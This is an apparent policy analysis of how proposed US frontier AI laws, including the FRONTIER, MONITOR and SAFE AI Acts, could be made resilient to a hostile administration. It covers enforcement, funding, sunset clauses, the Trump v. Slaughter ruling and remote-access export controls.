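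An AI law could bar new frontier releases until testing standards exist. Some proposals instead let developers release a model if government testers miss their deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines one such framework and concludes that its requirement for testing before release is only as binding as the testers' capacity allows, so an administration could weaken it by cutting staff. A ban that continues until the government acts avoids this problem, but understaffed testers could then hold up harmless models for months.

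### Enforcement by states and private parties

The June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have let state attorneys general enforce its duties alongside the federal attorney general. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says this means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". States could also have chosen to receive companies' confidential safety information, without which they would have struggled to detect violations.

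According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the bill would have let the federal government freeze and override a state's lawsuit by filing its own. A hostile attorney general could have filed a weak case and settled it cheaply. Some environmental laws limit this tactic by letting a government case block a private one only if the government pursues it diligently.

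Congress can also give private parties rights they can enforce in court, such as a right to see test results. It sometimes strengthens such rights after a dispute with an agency. On 1 December 2026 the House voted 419–4 to allow lawsuits against the Justice Department over certain redactions in its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (News From The States, *Trump's DOJ could be sued over handling of Epstein files*, 2026).

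The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that penalties must not depend on "political whims" and wants Congress to clearly direct federal agencies to impose them. Clear directions help, but enforcers outside the federal government are better protection, because courts have been reluctant to force officials to bring cases even when a law says they "shall".

### Funding, thresholds and sunset clauses

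A regulator that can spend fees from developers without annual approval from Congress is less exposed to budget cuts, though Congress can still reduce its funding. The Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve in 2024, but the next year Congress used budget reconciliation to nearly halve the maximum the bureau can draw.

If Congress lets an agency update a technical threshold, it can prevent abuse by requiring any new threshold to cover, for example, at least the ten most capable models on the market. The original number would apply until the agency replaced it.

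A sunset clause can win over doubtful legislators, but it also lets opponents block renewal later. Roll Call reports that long-term renewal has stalled for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats. An expiry date is more useful on a provision that weakens other protections, such as the June draft's three-year override of state AI laws.

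### *Trump v. Slaughter* and an independent AI regulator

Congress used to shield some regulators from presidents by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the court expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection.

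The ruling extends beyond one commission to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices lack such power, but gave federal courts and the Federal Reserve as his examples.

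An AI commission that wrote binding rules, licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power, so a president could dismiss its members at will. Such a commission might be easier to disable than a department. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent most of the year without the quorum it needed to decide cases.

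Congress can still create an independent body, but only to assist Congress itself. Roberts wrote that it may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Congress could therefore set up an office like GAO to test models and publish the results. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the office could not fine developers or block releases if Congress could remove its head. But the president could not order it to stop testing, and states and injured people could use its findings as evidence.

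The government's existing testers have no such protection. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The June draft would have written the centre into statute, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That would have made the centre harder to abolish without protecting its independence.

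### Three proposals and a hostile Commerce Department

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main federal control |
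|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and power to block dangerous models |

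If a Commerce Secretary wanted to free developers from federal duties, the state laws would be the most secure protection. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding certain new duties. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, warned that the bar could displace state laws even if the federal ones later failed in court.

The FRONTIER Act depends heavily on the department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July version for licensing private verifiers to judge developers' safety frameworks instead of fixing technical standards in law. Verifiers can adapt as models change, but a hostile department could license lax ones or none. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text created the office responsible for the rules in a single line of its definitions. A Secretary who left that office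 unstaffed would delay the licensing rules, although a firm that wanted to become a verifier could probably show lost business and sue over a missed deadline.

The July version also limited what a later, friendlier administration could do. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes that version's emergency orders as the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have had to justify each order at a hearing, and developers could have gone to court. These limits would have protected Anthropic much better than it was protected in June 2026, but they would also have stopped officials from using export controls for the same purpose.

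The MONITOR Act is less vulnerable to inaction. If developers need approval before a release, a department that does nothing leaves the model unreleased. A hostile Secretary would have to approve models, and courts review approvals more readily than decisions not to enforce. Anyone challenging an approval would still need standing, and the Secretary could approve nearly everything on little evidence. The advantage would disappear if the law treated an unanswered application as approved, or if the government declined to punish developers that released models without approval.

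Under the SAFE AI Act, a hostile Secretary could write weak standards, withdraw the evaluators and never use the power to limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The draft's liability rules would be harder to neutralise. They would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and if the injured parties can sue for themselves, they don't need a federal official's agreement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

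The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a serious weakness. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it after 20 July 2027, those measures would begin under the president who takes office in January 2029.

### Remote access to computing

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, partly overlaps with the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips, but it is broader. It would let the department control foreign users' remote access to technology covered by the export regulations, wherever the computers are. The November rule works through exports and transfers of chips, so it probably doesn't cover a data centre in Virginia that rents computing power to a Chinese customer.

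However, the rule already imposes a duty, while the bill would mainly grant a power that a Commerce Secretary could leave unused.

The department can repeal the November rule quickly, whereas repealing the Remote Access Security Act would usually take 60 Senate votes. But any licence requirement the department issued under the act would be an ordinary export rule, as easy to repeal as the November one. The act would therefore protect the department's authority from legal challenge but would not make the controls last longer.

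To make the controls last, Congress would have to write the licence requirement into the statute, with a computing threshold that applies unless the department replaces it within set limits. Cloud companies would probably resist this more than a bill that leaves the details to the department. The Senate has little time left to pass even the existing bill, which will lapse when the session ends in early January 2027.
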